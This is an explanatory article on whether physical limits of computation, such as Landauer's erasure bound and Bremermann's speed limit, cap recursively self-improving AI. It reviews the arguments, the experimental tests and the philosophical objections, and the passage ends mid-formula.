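# Physical limits of computation as ceilings on AI growth

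## The argument that physics caps AI growth

A computer takes up space, has mass, draws energy and gives off heat, and physics limits how much computing is possible with a given amount of each. Physicists and computer scientists have been working out these limits since the 1960s. Two of the best known are Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information, and Bremermann's limit, an early estimate of the most bits per second that one kilogram of matter can process. Some writers on artificial intelligence treat such limits as a ceiling on how capable an AI system could become by improving itself. Their argument has four premises, which use some terms from computing and physics.

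### Units and terms

A bit is the smallest unit of information, with a value of 0 or 1. A logical operation takes one or more bits and produces a new one. AND, for example, gives 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Chips combine many logical operations to do arithmetic. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and running a modern AI model consists mostly of these operations. FLOP measures an amount of computing, and FLOP/s measures the rate. Because one FLOP takes many logical operations, converting a limit stated in bits into FLOP requires an assumption about the circuit.

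Energy is measured in joules, and power, the rate of using energy, is measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) estimate that the human brain uses about 12 watts and list Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer, at 21 million watts. In an hour, the brain uses about 43,000 joules and Frontier about 76 billion. Computing efficiency is the number of operations performed per joule, written as FLOP/J.

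The hotter an object is, the more energy its atoms carry in their random jostling. That energy is typically about kT, where T is the temperature in kelvins, counted up from absolute zero, and k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Entropy measures the number of possible states on a logarithmic scale. If a system could be in any of W arrangements, given what an observer knows about it, its entropy is k ln W, so each doubling of W adds k ln 2. Ten coins under a cloth, for example, could lie in 1,024 arrangements of heads and tails, and an eleventh coin doubles that number. A bit of unknown value also doubles the number of arrangements, so it adds k ln 2 to the entropy. Multiplying this by the temperature T gives Landauer's limit, kT ln 2, which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

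Numbers this small and this large are best expressed in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million.

### Recursive self-improvement

The idea that AI might improve itself at a runaway pace goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good wrote the first draft in April 1963, according to a note of his reprinted in the blog post *Good 1964*.

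In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the step that Good left implicit. If people build a machine that designs better than they do, it can design something better than anything people can design. Since people designed the machine, it can design a better machine than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers also gave a version about speed, which he traced to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are AI systems running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to 4, so under these assumptions the speed passes every finite value within four years. Chalmers did not believe that speed would actually become infinite, writing, "Of course the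 laws of physics impose limitations here."

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it broadly, including everything from AI that helps a little with research that people still mostly do to AI that does all of it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) uses a stricter definition, under which a system that only buys more memory of the kind it already has does not qualify, because it has become no better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory.

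Much of the discussion leaves out hardware purchases and assumes that a self-improving system keeps the same machines and power supply, so that only its software changes. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considered a society of software minds under this fixed-hardware premise and wrote that an intelligence explosion "even with algorithmic improvements seems implausible". Some modelers differ with him over what better software can do with an unchanged machine. One of the models that Ord discusses also holds the amount of computing constant, on the ground that software might improve much faster than anyone can add hardware. The AI's research output is then that constant multiplied by the efficiency of its software, and if research raises efficiency strongly enough, output in the model still reaches infinity in a finite time.

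### The four premises

The ceiling argument is the argument that physical limits on computation cap how capable a self-improving AI system can become. It runs as follows.

- P1. Physics bounds the computing that a given stock of energy, mass and space can do.
- P2. The system has only a bounded stock of energy, mass and space.
- P3. Computing bounds capability: a system that can do only so much computing can become only so capable.
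- P4. The resulting cap is low enough, or near enough, to matter.

P1 and P2 together imply a maximum amount of computing. Adding P3 implies a maximum level of capability, and P4 makes that maximum important.

P2 can mean very different things, depending on what counts as the stock. Under the fixed-hardware premise, the stock is the hardware in one building today. At the other extreme, it is all the matter and energy a civilization could ever reach, which is also finite. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, a forum post, contains both readings. It cites Bremermann's and Landauer's limits, observes that exponential processes in a finite space level off, and points out that Earth has a limited amount of computing hardware at any one time. According to the post, an AI would also probably earn money and buy the machines it wanted, which would make the finite space much larger than the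 first data center.

P3 is the only premise about intelligence, and physics cannot establish it. Ord counts limits on computing as one of several possible ceilings, some of which would stop an AI system's growth well before hardware limits did.

P4 covers two claims that are easy to confuse. A cap is low if even the best system physics allows would be only modestly better than people or present AI. It is near if AI growth will reach it soon enough to affect plans. A cap that AI reaches in five years might still be high if progress until then is fast.

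### Efficiency, speed and totals

The limits that P1 refers to are of more than one kind, and a good deal of confusion comes from swapping one for another.

A bound on efficiency limits how many operations a computer can perform per joule. Landauer's limit is such a bound, because it sets a minimum heat per erased bit and therefore a maximum number of erasures per joule. The number of bits an AI system could erase in a year also depends on how many joules its owners can supply.

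A bound on speed caps the operations per second that a given quantity of matter can perform. Bremermann's limit, for example, is about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. This cap rises in proportion to mass, and the limit does not restrict how much mass can be used.

A bound on the total caps what the whole system can do per second. It equals the power supply multiplied by the efficiency, so calculating it requires knowing how many watts the system can draw as well as the constants of nature. P2 has to provide that figure for the power supply.

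Hutter made a related distinction between two ways computing can grow. In what he called an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter is turned into better and better computers, and growth ends when the matter has become the best computer that physics permits, a hypothetical material known as computronium. In an outward explosion, computers take up more and more matter without becoming more efficient, and growth ends when the accessible matter runs out. Limits on efficiency and speed restrain inward growth, but outward growth can continue without improvements in either. Hutter observed that computing was already growing both ways, with more computers as well as faster ones.

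The arithmetic behind a bound on the total is a single identity:

operations per second = power × operations per joule

Multiplying power in joules per second by efficiency in operations per joule gives operations per second. Stiefel and Coggan give Frontier's speed as 1.685 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which at 21 million watts is about 80 billion FLOP per joule. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, applies the same formula to a whole civilization by also multiplying by the share of its power that it can spare for computing.

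A machine that draws 1,000 watts and has chips that perform 10 billion operations per joule performs 10 trillion operations per second. Its owners can make it ten times faster by supplying ten times the power to ten times as many chips, or by installing chips that are ten times as efficient. Both options require changing the hardware. If the hardware stays the same, the supply limits the watts and the chips limit the operations per joule, so the machine will never exceed 10 trillion operations per second, however many times its software rewrites itself.

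Better software can make those operations accomplish more. If a task takes 1,000 trillion operations, it runs for 100 seconds on this machine. A better program that needs only 100 trillion would finish in 10 seconds. The machine would still perform the same number of operations per second, but its effective compute, meaning the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software, would be ten times higher. Fixing the hardware therefore settles P2 but leaves P3 open. To show that a capped rate of operations caps capability, the argument also needs a limit on how efficient the software can become.

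### Who has used the argument

Few authors set out all four premises, and some who invoke physical limits reject P4 outright. A clear example is Yampolskiy's 2015 conference paper, *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, which collects reasons why recursive self-improvement might fail or stall, starting with physics. Yampolskiy argues that because all software runs on hardware, the hardware limits studied by Bremermann, Lloyd and others apply to any AI, and that no future kind of machine will escape them. To link computing to intelligence, he argues that more complex systems have more parts, which need more matter, so the matter available in the universe sets a "definite theoretical upper limit on achievable intelligence".

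This covers P1 to P3, with P2 in its widest form, but Yampolskiy gives no figures for the limits and says in the same passage that computers are "obviously far away" from them. He suspects that software obstacles may be more serious. In the longer version of the paper, he adds that a system that reached the physical limits would look like a superintelligence to people today, and that it could expand outward, converting the matter around it into computers. Two years later he published *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a title that suggests he did not think physics had settled the question.

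Chalmers and Hutter both grant that physics rules out literally infinite growth. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere close to the physical limits, which would leave machines room to go far beyond them. Hutter says that turning the whole planet into computronium would change the world so much that he regards the result as a reasonable approximation to a true singularity. Others cite the limits as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that the computer scientist Toby Walsh lists a physical upper bound on intelligence among the reasons self-improvement may prove hard.

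More recent versions tend to be about energy, and they do assert P4. Stiefel and Coggan estimate the power a superintelligence would need by multiplying the power of one brain (12 watts), the factor by which computers are less efficient than brains (2.7 × 10¹³), the number of brains to outdo (8 billion) and the margin of superiority (3). The product is about 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts. Even a machine that had to outdo only one brain would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, roughly 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. The estimate depends mostly on the efficiency factor, which they derive from the electricity used in a detailed simulation of brain tissue, scaled up to a human brain and corrected for running some 30,000 times slower than real tissue. The factor therefore describes particular chips running a particular kind of program. Stiefel and Coggan accept this limitation, and consider superintelligence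 out of reach for present semiconductor technology but do not call it impossible in principle.

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, made a similar argument in a December 2025 post, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He started from the premise that "computation is physical". He argued that any system needs resources to improve, that each further step takes exponentially more of them, and that AI chips stopped getting meaningfully better for their price around 2018. He concluded that a self-improving AI would make incremental gains rather than runaway ones, and predicted that the strategy of building ever larger models would work for one or two more years. This is P4 in its "near" form, and it relies on engineering trends and diminishing returns without appealing to Landauer or Bremermann.

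Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether energy supply and heat disposal limit AI growth. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) expect thermodynamics and the Earth's finite capacity to absorb heat to become the main bottleneck on AI within decades if computing keeps growing exponentially. Sharma concludes from a calculation that today's energy supply could already support far more machine cognition than humanity uses, so physical capacity is not the binding constraint.

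Some papers build the limits into equations for self-improvement. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) starts with a facility's electric power, subtracts cooling and conversion losses, and uses Landauer's limit to calculate the most bits that the remaining power could erase each second. It then multiplies that figure by the largest gain in capability that one erased bit can bring. This last quantity expresses P3 as a number, and the cap on improvement is only as reliable as the support for its value. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simpler condition, that the computing a new capability requires must not exceed what existing infrastructure can support. According to the paper, constraints on power, cooling, networking and the pace of construction could cause that condition to fail well before any fundamental limit was reached. Forethought's *How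 Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* uses the limits to estimate how many orders of magnitude of effective compute remain between present AI and the ceiling.

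## The least heat needed to erase a bit

A bit of unknown value carries k ln 2 of entropy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that when a computer erases such a bit, this entropy must move elsewhere, normally leaving the machine as heat. The resulting minimum heat per erased bit is the best-tested support for P1, the premise that physics bounds how much computing a given stock of energy can do.

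### From lost information to heat

When a computer resets a memory cell to 0, the cell may have held either 0 or 1 before, and the final 0 doesn't show which. Such an operation is many-to-one, or logically irreversible. AND is another example, because the inputs 00, 01 and 10 all give 0. NOT, which swaps 0 and 1, is one-to-one, because each output comes from only one input.

The laws of motion of an isolated system are also one-to-one. Two states that differ by even one particle never evolve into the same state. If the system could be in any of 2,000 states now, it could still be in any of 2,000 states in an hour. A memory cell that went from two possible states to one would break this rule if it were isolated, but it is part of a larger system that includes the rest of the chip, the power supply and the room. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011),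 by Landauer's IBM colleague Charles Bennett, makes this argument by separating the parts of the machine that encode data from everything else, since only the whole has to obey the one-to-one rule.

If a cell could hold 0 or 1 and everything else could be in any of 1,000 arrangements, the whole has 2,000 possible states. After the reset the cell has only one possible value, but the whole must still have 2,000 possible states, so everything else must now have 2,000 possible arrangements. The real numbers are vastly larger, but the number of arrangements still doubles, which adds k ln 2 to the entropy of the surroundings. A body at temperature T that absorbs heat Q gains entropy Q/T, so k ln 2 of entropy corresponds to kT ln 2 of heat. Bennett notes that entropy can also leave in other ways, for example by disordering something outside the computer, but heat is the usual form.

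A mechanical model gives the same figure. A box contains a single gas molecule, and a partition divides the box in half. A molecule on the left stands for 0, and one on the right for 1. To erase the bit, an operator pulls out the partition, slowly slides a piston in from the right as far as the middle, and puts the partition back. The molecule is now on the left wherever it started. Its collisions with the piston produce an average pressure of kT/V, where V is the volume open to it. The work of pushing against that pressure while the volume halves is

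∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2, taken from half the box to the whole box.

The box stays at the temperature of its surroundings, so the molecule has the same average energy at the end as at the start, and all the work leaves the box as heat.

Other many-to-one operations have their own minimum heat. If the four possible inputs to an AND gate are equally likely, they carry two bits of entropy. The output is 0 three times out of four, so it carries only 0.81 bits. A gate that discards its inputs therefore loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 0.82 kT of heat.

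Erasing one bit at 300 kelvins takes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

### Why refrigeration gains nothing

Because the limit is proportional to temperature, it falls to 2.87 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit at 3 kelvins, where one joule is enough for 3.5 × 10²² erasures. Cooling a computer seems like an easy way to get a hundred times as many erasures from each joule.

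However, heat does not flow from a cold machine into a warm room by itself. A refrigerator has to pump it, and the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy does not fall on average, sets the least work the pump needs. Moving heat Q from a cold temperature T₁ to a warm temperature T₂ takes at least Q(T₂ − T₁)/T₁. For a computer at 3 kelvins in a room at 300, that is 99 joules of work for every joule of heat. Adding the heat of the erasure to the work of pumping it out gives

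kT₁ ln 2 + k(T₂ − T₁) ln 2 = kT₂ ln 2,

which is the room-temperature limit again. Real refrigerators need more work than the minimum, so by this measure the cooled computer does slightly worse than the warm one.

In *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2024) give a general form of the limit that covers this case. For each reservoir around the system, the heat that flows in is divided by the reservoir's temperature. The sum of these ratios, in units of k, must be at least as large as the drop in the system's entropy. If all the heat ends up in a warm room, the room's temperature sets the bound. Only colder surroundings, such as deep space, lower it.

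### Operations that erase nothing

People often describe Landauer's limit as the minimum energy needed for every logical operation. That idea predates Landauer's work, and Bennett traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann and the physicists Dennis Gabor and Léon Brillouin, who assumed that each elementary act of information processing, whether measuring, copying or calculating, takes about kT of energy.

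Landauer's derivation does not imply a minimum heat for a one-to-one operation, because the number of possible states of the data stays the same and the surroundings need not absorb any heat. Copying a bit x into a blank register y is one-to-one. Bennett writes it as y := y + x, and y := y − x undoes it by clearing y. A computer that still holds another copy of a bit can therefore, in principle, reset that bit without releasing heat.

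Experiments support the distinction between operations that erase information and those that don't. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test in which moving charge gradually across a resistor, without erasing information, could lose far less energy than kT ln 2. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* cites a measured loss of 0.01 kT for a logically reversible operation on a bit whose energy was 30 kT. A computer that used only such operations would avoid Landauer's limit, which is the aim of reversible computing.

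The bits inside a running program follow from its input, so someone who knew the input could work them out, and in that sense they have no entropy to lose. According to Bennett, a standard erasure still releases kT ln 2 of heat when the bit is known. Erasing random data is reversible overall because the surroundings gain as much entropy as the data lose, but with known data nothing offsets that gain, and the heat is pure waste. Bennett compares this to letting a gas expand freely into an empty space and then using work to compress it again.

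### Measuring the limit

10⁻²¹ joules is far too small for an ordinary heat measurement, so Landauer's limit went untested for about fifty years. Physicists then learned to calculate the heat released by a single particle from its path and the forces on it. A group led from Lyon published the first direct test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full.

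Their memory was a silica bead, two micrometers wide, in water. A laser beam switching rapidly between two points held the bead in one of two wells, which stood for 0 and 1. At full power, the energy barrier between the wells was more than 8 kT, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds on average to cross it. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser until the barrier was about 2.2 kT, moved the water cell so that drag pushed the bead toward the 0 well with growing force, and then restored the barrier. Equal numbers of runs began in each well, and the procedure was the same for both. They repeated each version a few hundred times.

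The pushes lasted between 5 and 40 seconds, and slower ones released less heat. On the curve that Bérut and colleagues fitted to their results, a 5-second push releases about 2.3 kT and a 30-second push about 1.0 kT. Extending the curve to an infinitely slow push gives 0.72 kT, close to the predicted kT ln 2, or 0.69 kT. These averages include only the runs in which the bead finished in the correct well. In the slowest version, about a fifth of the runs failed. The average over all runs of that version was 0.26 kT, which is below kT ln 2 but above the theoretical minimum of 0.19 kT for an eraser that fails this often.

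Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure. A camera located a fluorescent particle 200 nanometers wide, and every 10 milliseconds a computer adjusted voltages to push the particle as if it sat in a landscape with two wells. This let them raise the barrier to 13 kT, high enough to prevent accidental hops between the wells. The particle needed about 15 seconds to diffuse from one well to the other. On their fitted curve, an erasure lasting that long took about 2.1 kT of work, and an infinitely slow one would take 0.71 ± 0.03 kT.

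They also ran a control, in which they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but did not tilt the landscape toward either well. The particle could end up in either well, so both states remained possible. The work for an infinitely slow cycle was 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. Since the two procedures were otherwise nearly identical, the difference suggests that the work of erasure comes from the loss of a possible state. The limit applies to the average work, and individual erasures varied a good deal. Some took less than kT ln 2, and a few took negative work because molecular collisions happened to push the particle in the right direction.

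In *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits*, Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2016) used magnets, which are closer to computer hardware than beads in water. The magnets were flat pieces of nickel-iron alloy, less than 100 nanometers across and 10 thick. Each pointed one way or the other along its longer axis, representing 0 or 1. A magnetic field across that axis removed the barrier between the two directions, and a field along the axis then set every magnet to 1. The researchers tracked the magnetization with a laser and calculated the energy absorbed from the area enclosed by the graph of magnetization against field.

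At 300 kelvins, five trials gave an average of 6.09 ± 1.43 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 1.45 kT, roughly twice Landauer's limit. A wider set of runs between 300 and 400 kelvins gave 4.2 ± 0.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Hong and colleagues describe their result as within two standard deviations of the limit, which is true of the wider set, but the room-temperature average is slightly more than two standard deviations above it. They attribute most of the excess to magnets whose axes were misaligned by about a degree. A full sweep of the magnetic field took 20 minutes, and the figures exclude the energy used to generate the field.

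*Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* describes an experiment that reversed the exchange, using one bit of information to extract nearly kT ln 2 of work with a single electron at about 0.1 kelvins. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reports an erasure that took less than kT ln 2, using a trap whose two wells differed in shape. This is consistent with the general form of the limit, because a particle that ends in the roomier well has more possible positions, so its entropy falls by less than k ln 2.

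Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, extended the tests to thousands of interacting atoms. They prepared two parallel clouds of ultracold rubidium between which atoms could tunnel, cut the connection in about 2 milliseconds, and followed the clouds for up to 65 milliseconds. They treated one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its environment, then compared the system's change in entropy with the energy the environment received and the correlations between system and environment. The results agreed with quantum theory. The experiment tested the more general relation between entropy and energy, of which the erasure limit is a special case. It did not erase a bit, so it doesn't measure how close erasure can come to kT ln 2.

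### Why real machines release more

Erasing a bit faster releases more heat. In both particle experiments, the excess over kT ln 2 was inversely proportional to the time taken. If the curve from Lyon held for a push of one second, the bead would release almost 9 kT, about 13 times the limit.

These tests are slow partly because the apparatus is large. The time a particle needs to diffuse between two wells grows with the square of the distance between them. If Jun and colleagues had placed their wells 5 nanometers apart instead of 5 micrometers, a particle that diffused equally fast would have crossed in 15 microseconds instead of 15 seconds. A small memory can therefore work much faster for the same excess heat, although the trade-off between speed and heat remains.

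Wolpert and colleagues describe theorems about this trade-off from stochastic thermodynamics, the study of heat and entropy in small systems far from equilibrium. One theorem sets a minimum for the entropy that a process creates beyond Landauer's limit. For completely erasing a random bit, the minimum is k/(2A), where A is the average number of times the system jumps between its states during the process. With an average of ten jumps, the extra heat is at least 0.05 kT. Jumps take time, so a device that has to finish sooner makes fewer of them, and the minimum rises.

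The minimum heat also depends on how reliably the bit is erased. Under the formula that Bérut and colleagues use, erasure that succeeds 95 percent of the time must release at least 0.49 kT, erasure that succeeds 99 percent of the time 0.64 kT, and perfect erasure 0.69 kT. In theory, going from 95 percent to perfect reliability adds only about 0.2 kT to the minimum. In practice, the device also needs a barrier high enough to hold the result. In simulations of the Lyon procedure, a barrier of 8 kT gave about 94 percent success, and one of 15 kT about 99 percent. In *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*, Neri and López-Suárez (2016) measured the relation between heat and errors in a micromechanical memory, where the heat also came close to the expected limit.

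The requirement can be much higher for a steady signal, such as the current through a transistor. Wolpert and colleagues discuss a theorem under which a system in a steady state must create entropy of at least 2k times the square of the mean current, divided by the current's variance. If the standard deviation is 10 percent of the mean, the minimum is 200k. At 1 percent it is 20,000k, or 20,000 kT of heat, even if no bit is erased.

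Computers also release extra heat because they use the same hardware for different data. A physical process that is as efficient as possible for one pattern of inputs wastes energy on others. Suppose an eraser designed for bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1 receives bits that are 0 nine times out of ten. Those bits carry only 0.33k of entropy each, so a process designed for them could release as little as 0.33 kT per bit. The eraser releases 0.69 kT, and the difference is waste. When the bit is always 0, all the heat the eraser releases is waste, as in Bennett's case of known data.

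Correlations between bits have a similar effect. Two bits that always agree contain only one bit of entropy together, but a computer that erases them separately must release at least the heat needed to erase two. Wolpert and colleagues point out that a clocked chip repeats the same physical process in every cycle while the distribution of its data changes. That process cannot be the most efficient one for every distribution, so some waste is unavoidable until the data settle into a repeating pattern.

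For these reasons, they call Landauer's bound "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers". It can even be zero for a machine that runs continuously. If each new random input restores the entropy that the last erasure removed, the machine's entropy does not change over a cycle, and the general form of the limit requires no net heat. The machine may still give off a great deal of heat. Ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins from genetic instructions, come within about a factor of ten of the bound, but artificial computers exceed it by several orders of magnitude.

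The extra energy losses make P1 stricter, because a machine subject to them performs fewer operations per joule than kT ln 2 alone would allow. They also make the cap harder to state, because Landauer's limit depends only on temperature, while the newer bounds depend on how fast the device runs, how precise its signals are and what data it receives. An AI system that redesigned its own hardware could change all three.

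### Norton's objection

John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, argues that nobody has properly proved Landauer's principle. In *Waiting for Landauer* (2011), he attributes the k ln 2 of entropy in the molecule-in-a-box model to removing the partition, a wasteful step that lets the molecule move through the whole box. The model therefore shows how much entropy one inefficient procedure creates, but leaves open whether a better one exists. Norton also rejects the argument from counting states. Before the erasure, the molecule is confined to one half of the box, even if nobody knows which, so moving it to the left half does not shrink the space available to it.

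Ladyman and Robertson answer in *Going Round in Circles* that a reset has to work for either starting value. Someone who knew that the molecule was on the right could simply turn the box around without generating heat, but they would need a record of the data to choose that procedure. If the record is counted as part of the machine, this reset removes only one of two copies of the data, so no information is lost. The counting argument applies to a single procedure that takes the molecule from either half of the box to the same final state without relying on such a record.

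Norton (2025), in *Too Good to be True*, comes close to granting this. He calculates the entropy created when one procedure resets both states of a memory, and finds that it depends on the volume of physical states that represent each value and does not generally match the entropy that information theory assigns to the data. For a symmetrical memory, with equal volumes, his formula gives k ln 2 whatever the probabilities of 0 and 1. He objects that the probabilities describing someone's ignorance of a stored bit are different from those of a molecule that actually moves around. This objection counts against treating information entropy and heat as interchangeable, but does not change the figure for an ordinary bit.

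Norton also argues that proofs of Landauer's principle are circular. In 2007 Ladyman and three co-authors offered a proof that begins with an imagined machine that erases a bit while releasing less heat than Landauer's limit. They connect it to a one-molecule gas that draws heat from its surroundings and turns it into work. Completing the cycle requires erasing a record of where the molecule was, and if that released less heat than the limit, the whole device would turn heat into work with no other effect. The second law forbids this, so the imagined machine cannot exist. Norton and his colleague John Earman had already objected that arguments of this type assume the second law and so add nothing fundamental to it. Bennett largely agrees. He calls Landauer's principle in a sense a restatement of the second law, but defends it as a way of showing where the heat must be released. That is enough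 for the ceiling argument, since a limit that follows from the second law is as secure as the law itself.

Norton also argues that the idealized steps in the 2007 proof contradict the law that the proof assumes. He suggests that one could remove the partition, put it back, check where the molecule is, and repeat until it is on the left, which would erase the bit without dissipation. In *Landauer Defended*, Ladyman and Robertson maintain that their proof does not permit such processes, because the result of the check has to be stored somewhere. Norton replies in *Author's Reply to Landauer Defended* (2013) that their definition of a permissible operation excludes physically possible processes. Bennett attributes the overlooked dissipation in a related scheme to the program itself. If a device runs one routine for "left" and another for "right", and both then return to the same first instruction,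 two states have merged into one, which is a many-to-one operation even if the program has no explicit "erase" instruction.

Norton's most far-reaching objection concerns fluctuations, the random thermal motions that dominate at the scale of molecules. The standard theory assumes that a process can release as little heat as one likes if it runs slowly enough, with the driving force barely exceeding the resistance. In *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation*, Norton (2013) argues that such a process never reliably finishes at this scale. In the one-molecule box, if the piston were light enough for the molecule to support, collisions would fling it up and down through the whole volume of the gas instead of moving it slowly and smoothly.

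By his calculation, if a step creates entropy ΔS, the odds that the system is in the final state rather than back in the initial one are exp(ΔS/k) to 1. Creating k ln 2 gives odds of only 2 to 1, while 3k gives about 20 to 1 and 25k about 70 billion to 1. Every step must create this entropy, whether or not it erases anything, and lowering the temperature does not reduce the amount required. On this view, von Neumann's rule of about kT per operation was roughly right.

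Ladyman and Robertson question the premise that each step goes forward by chance fluctuation. In *Shakin' All Over* (2020), the philosopher Wayne Myrvold instead proves Landauer's principle in a way that includes fluctuations and does not assume that perfectly reversible processes are available. Myrvold and Norton later explained in *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"* (2023) that they had been calculating different things. Myrvold counts the entropy created in the memory and its heat bath, but leaves out whatever moves the pistons or changes the fields, which Norton includes. Their results are compatible, and Norton's implies that total dissipation exceeds Landauer's limit even where the limit holds.

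The experiments cannot establish how large that total must be. Jun and colleagues calculated the work done on their particle and deliberately left out the camera, the computer and the lighting. Their control result of 0.05 kT shows that the particle itself can go through a cycle with almost no loss, which Norton's argument does not rule out. It may also be possible to spread the dissipation he identifies over many bits, because it occurs at each step the machinery takes and one step can act on many bits. In Hong's experiment, for example, a single sweep of the field reset all the magnets.

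If designers could not share this dissipation, it would tighten P1 considerably. At 25k per step and 300 kelvins, one joule would cover about 10¹⁹ steps, roughly 1/36 of the erasures that Landauer's limit allows. Even a computer that never erased anything would have to dissipate this energy.

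## Bremermann's limit and the quantum bound on speed

Landauer's limit concerns the heat released per erased bit and does not cap a computer's speed. In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, conjectured that no system, "whether artificial or living", can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass. His argument was faulty, but a theorem proved in 1998 gives a similar number.

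### From mass to bits per second

A computer has to represent information physically, and Bremermann supposed that it does so with energy. If instruments can tell two energies apart only when they differ by at least ΔE, a component whose energy ranges from zero to 15ΔE has 16 distinguishable levels and can hold 4 bits. Fifteen components that each have an energy of either zero or ΔE need no more energy in total, but can hold 15 bits. A machine can therefore hold at most one bit per ΔE.

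The most energy a machine of mass m can have is mc², by Einstein's formula, where c is the speed of light. For the smallest usable ΔE, Bremermann turned to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in the form ΔE Δt ≥ h, where h is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds). He took this to mean that measuring an energy to within ΔE needs a time of at least h/ΔE. A machine that uses all its energy in this way can then process at most mc²/h bits per second, which for one kilogram is

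c²/h ≈ (8.99 × 10¹⁶) / (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second.

Bremermann's own figure is a little higher because he rounded up. He used "processing" to mean sending bits through the channels inside a computer, for example between its memory and its arithmetic unit. The mass includes the power supply, so the limit applies to a self-contained machine. He thought the estimate was generous because some of the mass would have to serve as measuring apparatus and reliable computing needs redundancy.

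### The flaw in the argument

The weak step is the relation between energy and time. For position and momentum, the uncertainty principle is a theorem about statistical spread, meaning how widely the results vary when experimenters measure many identically prepared particles (Conlon, Shajilal and colleagues, *100 ± Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty*, 2026). The theorem for energy and time limits how fast a system can change. The spread in the system's energy, multiplied by the time over which its measurable properties change, is at least ħ/2, where ħ is h/2π (Bekenstein and Schiffer, *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, 1990). A system with a small energy spread must therefore change slowly, but the theorem does not prevent someone from measuring its energy quickly.

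Bekenstein and Schiffer say the popular version, which Bremermann used, "is not a theorem". In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd calls the measurement reading a fallacy and credits the physicists Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm with refuting it.

Bremermann's formula has held up better than his derivation. Bekenstein and Schiffer counted the quantum states available to a signal and showed that a single channel with at most energy E per signal can carry no more than E/h bits per second. Setting E = mc² gives Bremermann's limit. However, their result applies to communication, and Bremermann's claim that the number of channels makes no difference is only partly right. For orderly parallel channels, they found that the cap rises with the logarithm of the number of channels, reaching about ten times E/h for a thousand of them. When the receiver cannot know in advance which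 channels will carry the signal, the cap no longer depends on the number of channels, and his claim roughly holds.

Bremermann also ignored the machine's size. If a processor performs its steps one after another, a signal has to cross it between steps, so a smaller processor can be faster. But if its mass is packed into too small a space, it collapses into a black hole. Gorelik (2009) combined these constraints in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* and found that a serial processor can process at most about 10⁴³ bits per second, whatever its mass. Bremermann's paper reports a stricter estimate by W. W. Bledsoe, who assumed materials no denser than those on Earth and calculated that fetching anything from memory takes at least 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Many processors working in parallel can together exceed either rate.

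### The Margolus–Levitin bound

In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), Margolus and Levitin avoided the question of measurement time by asking how quickly a system can change from one state to a fully distinguishable one. Two quantum states are fully distinguishable, or orthogonal, if a suitable measurement can tell them apart every time. The 0 and 1 of a reliable memory must be orthogonal, so Levitin and Toffoli, in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (2009), treat a move between orthogonal states as the elementary step of a computation.

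The theorem states that a system with average energy E above its ground state, the lowest energy it can have, needs a time of at least

t ≥ πħ/2E = h/4E

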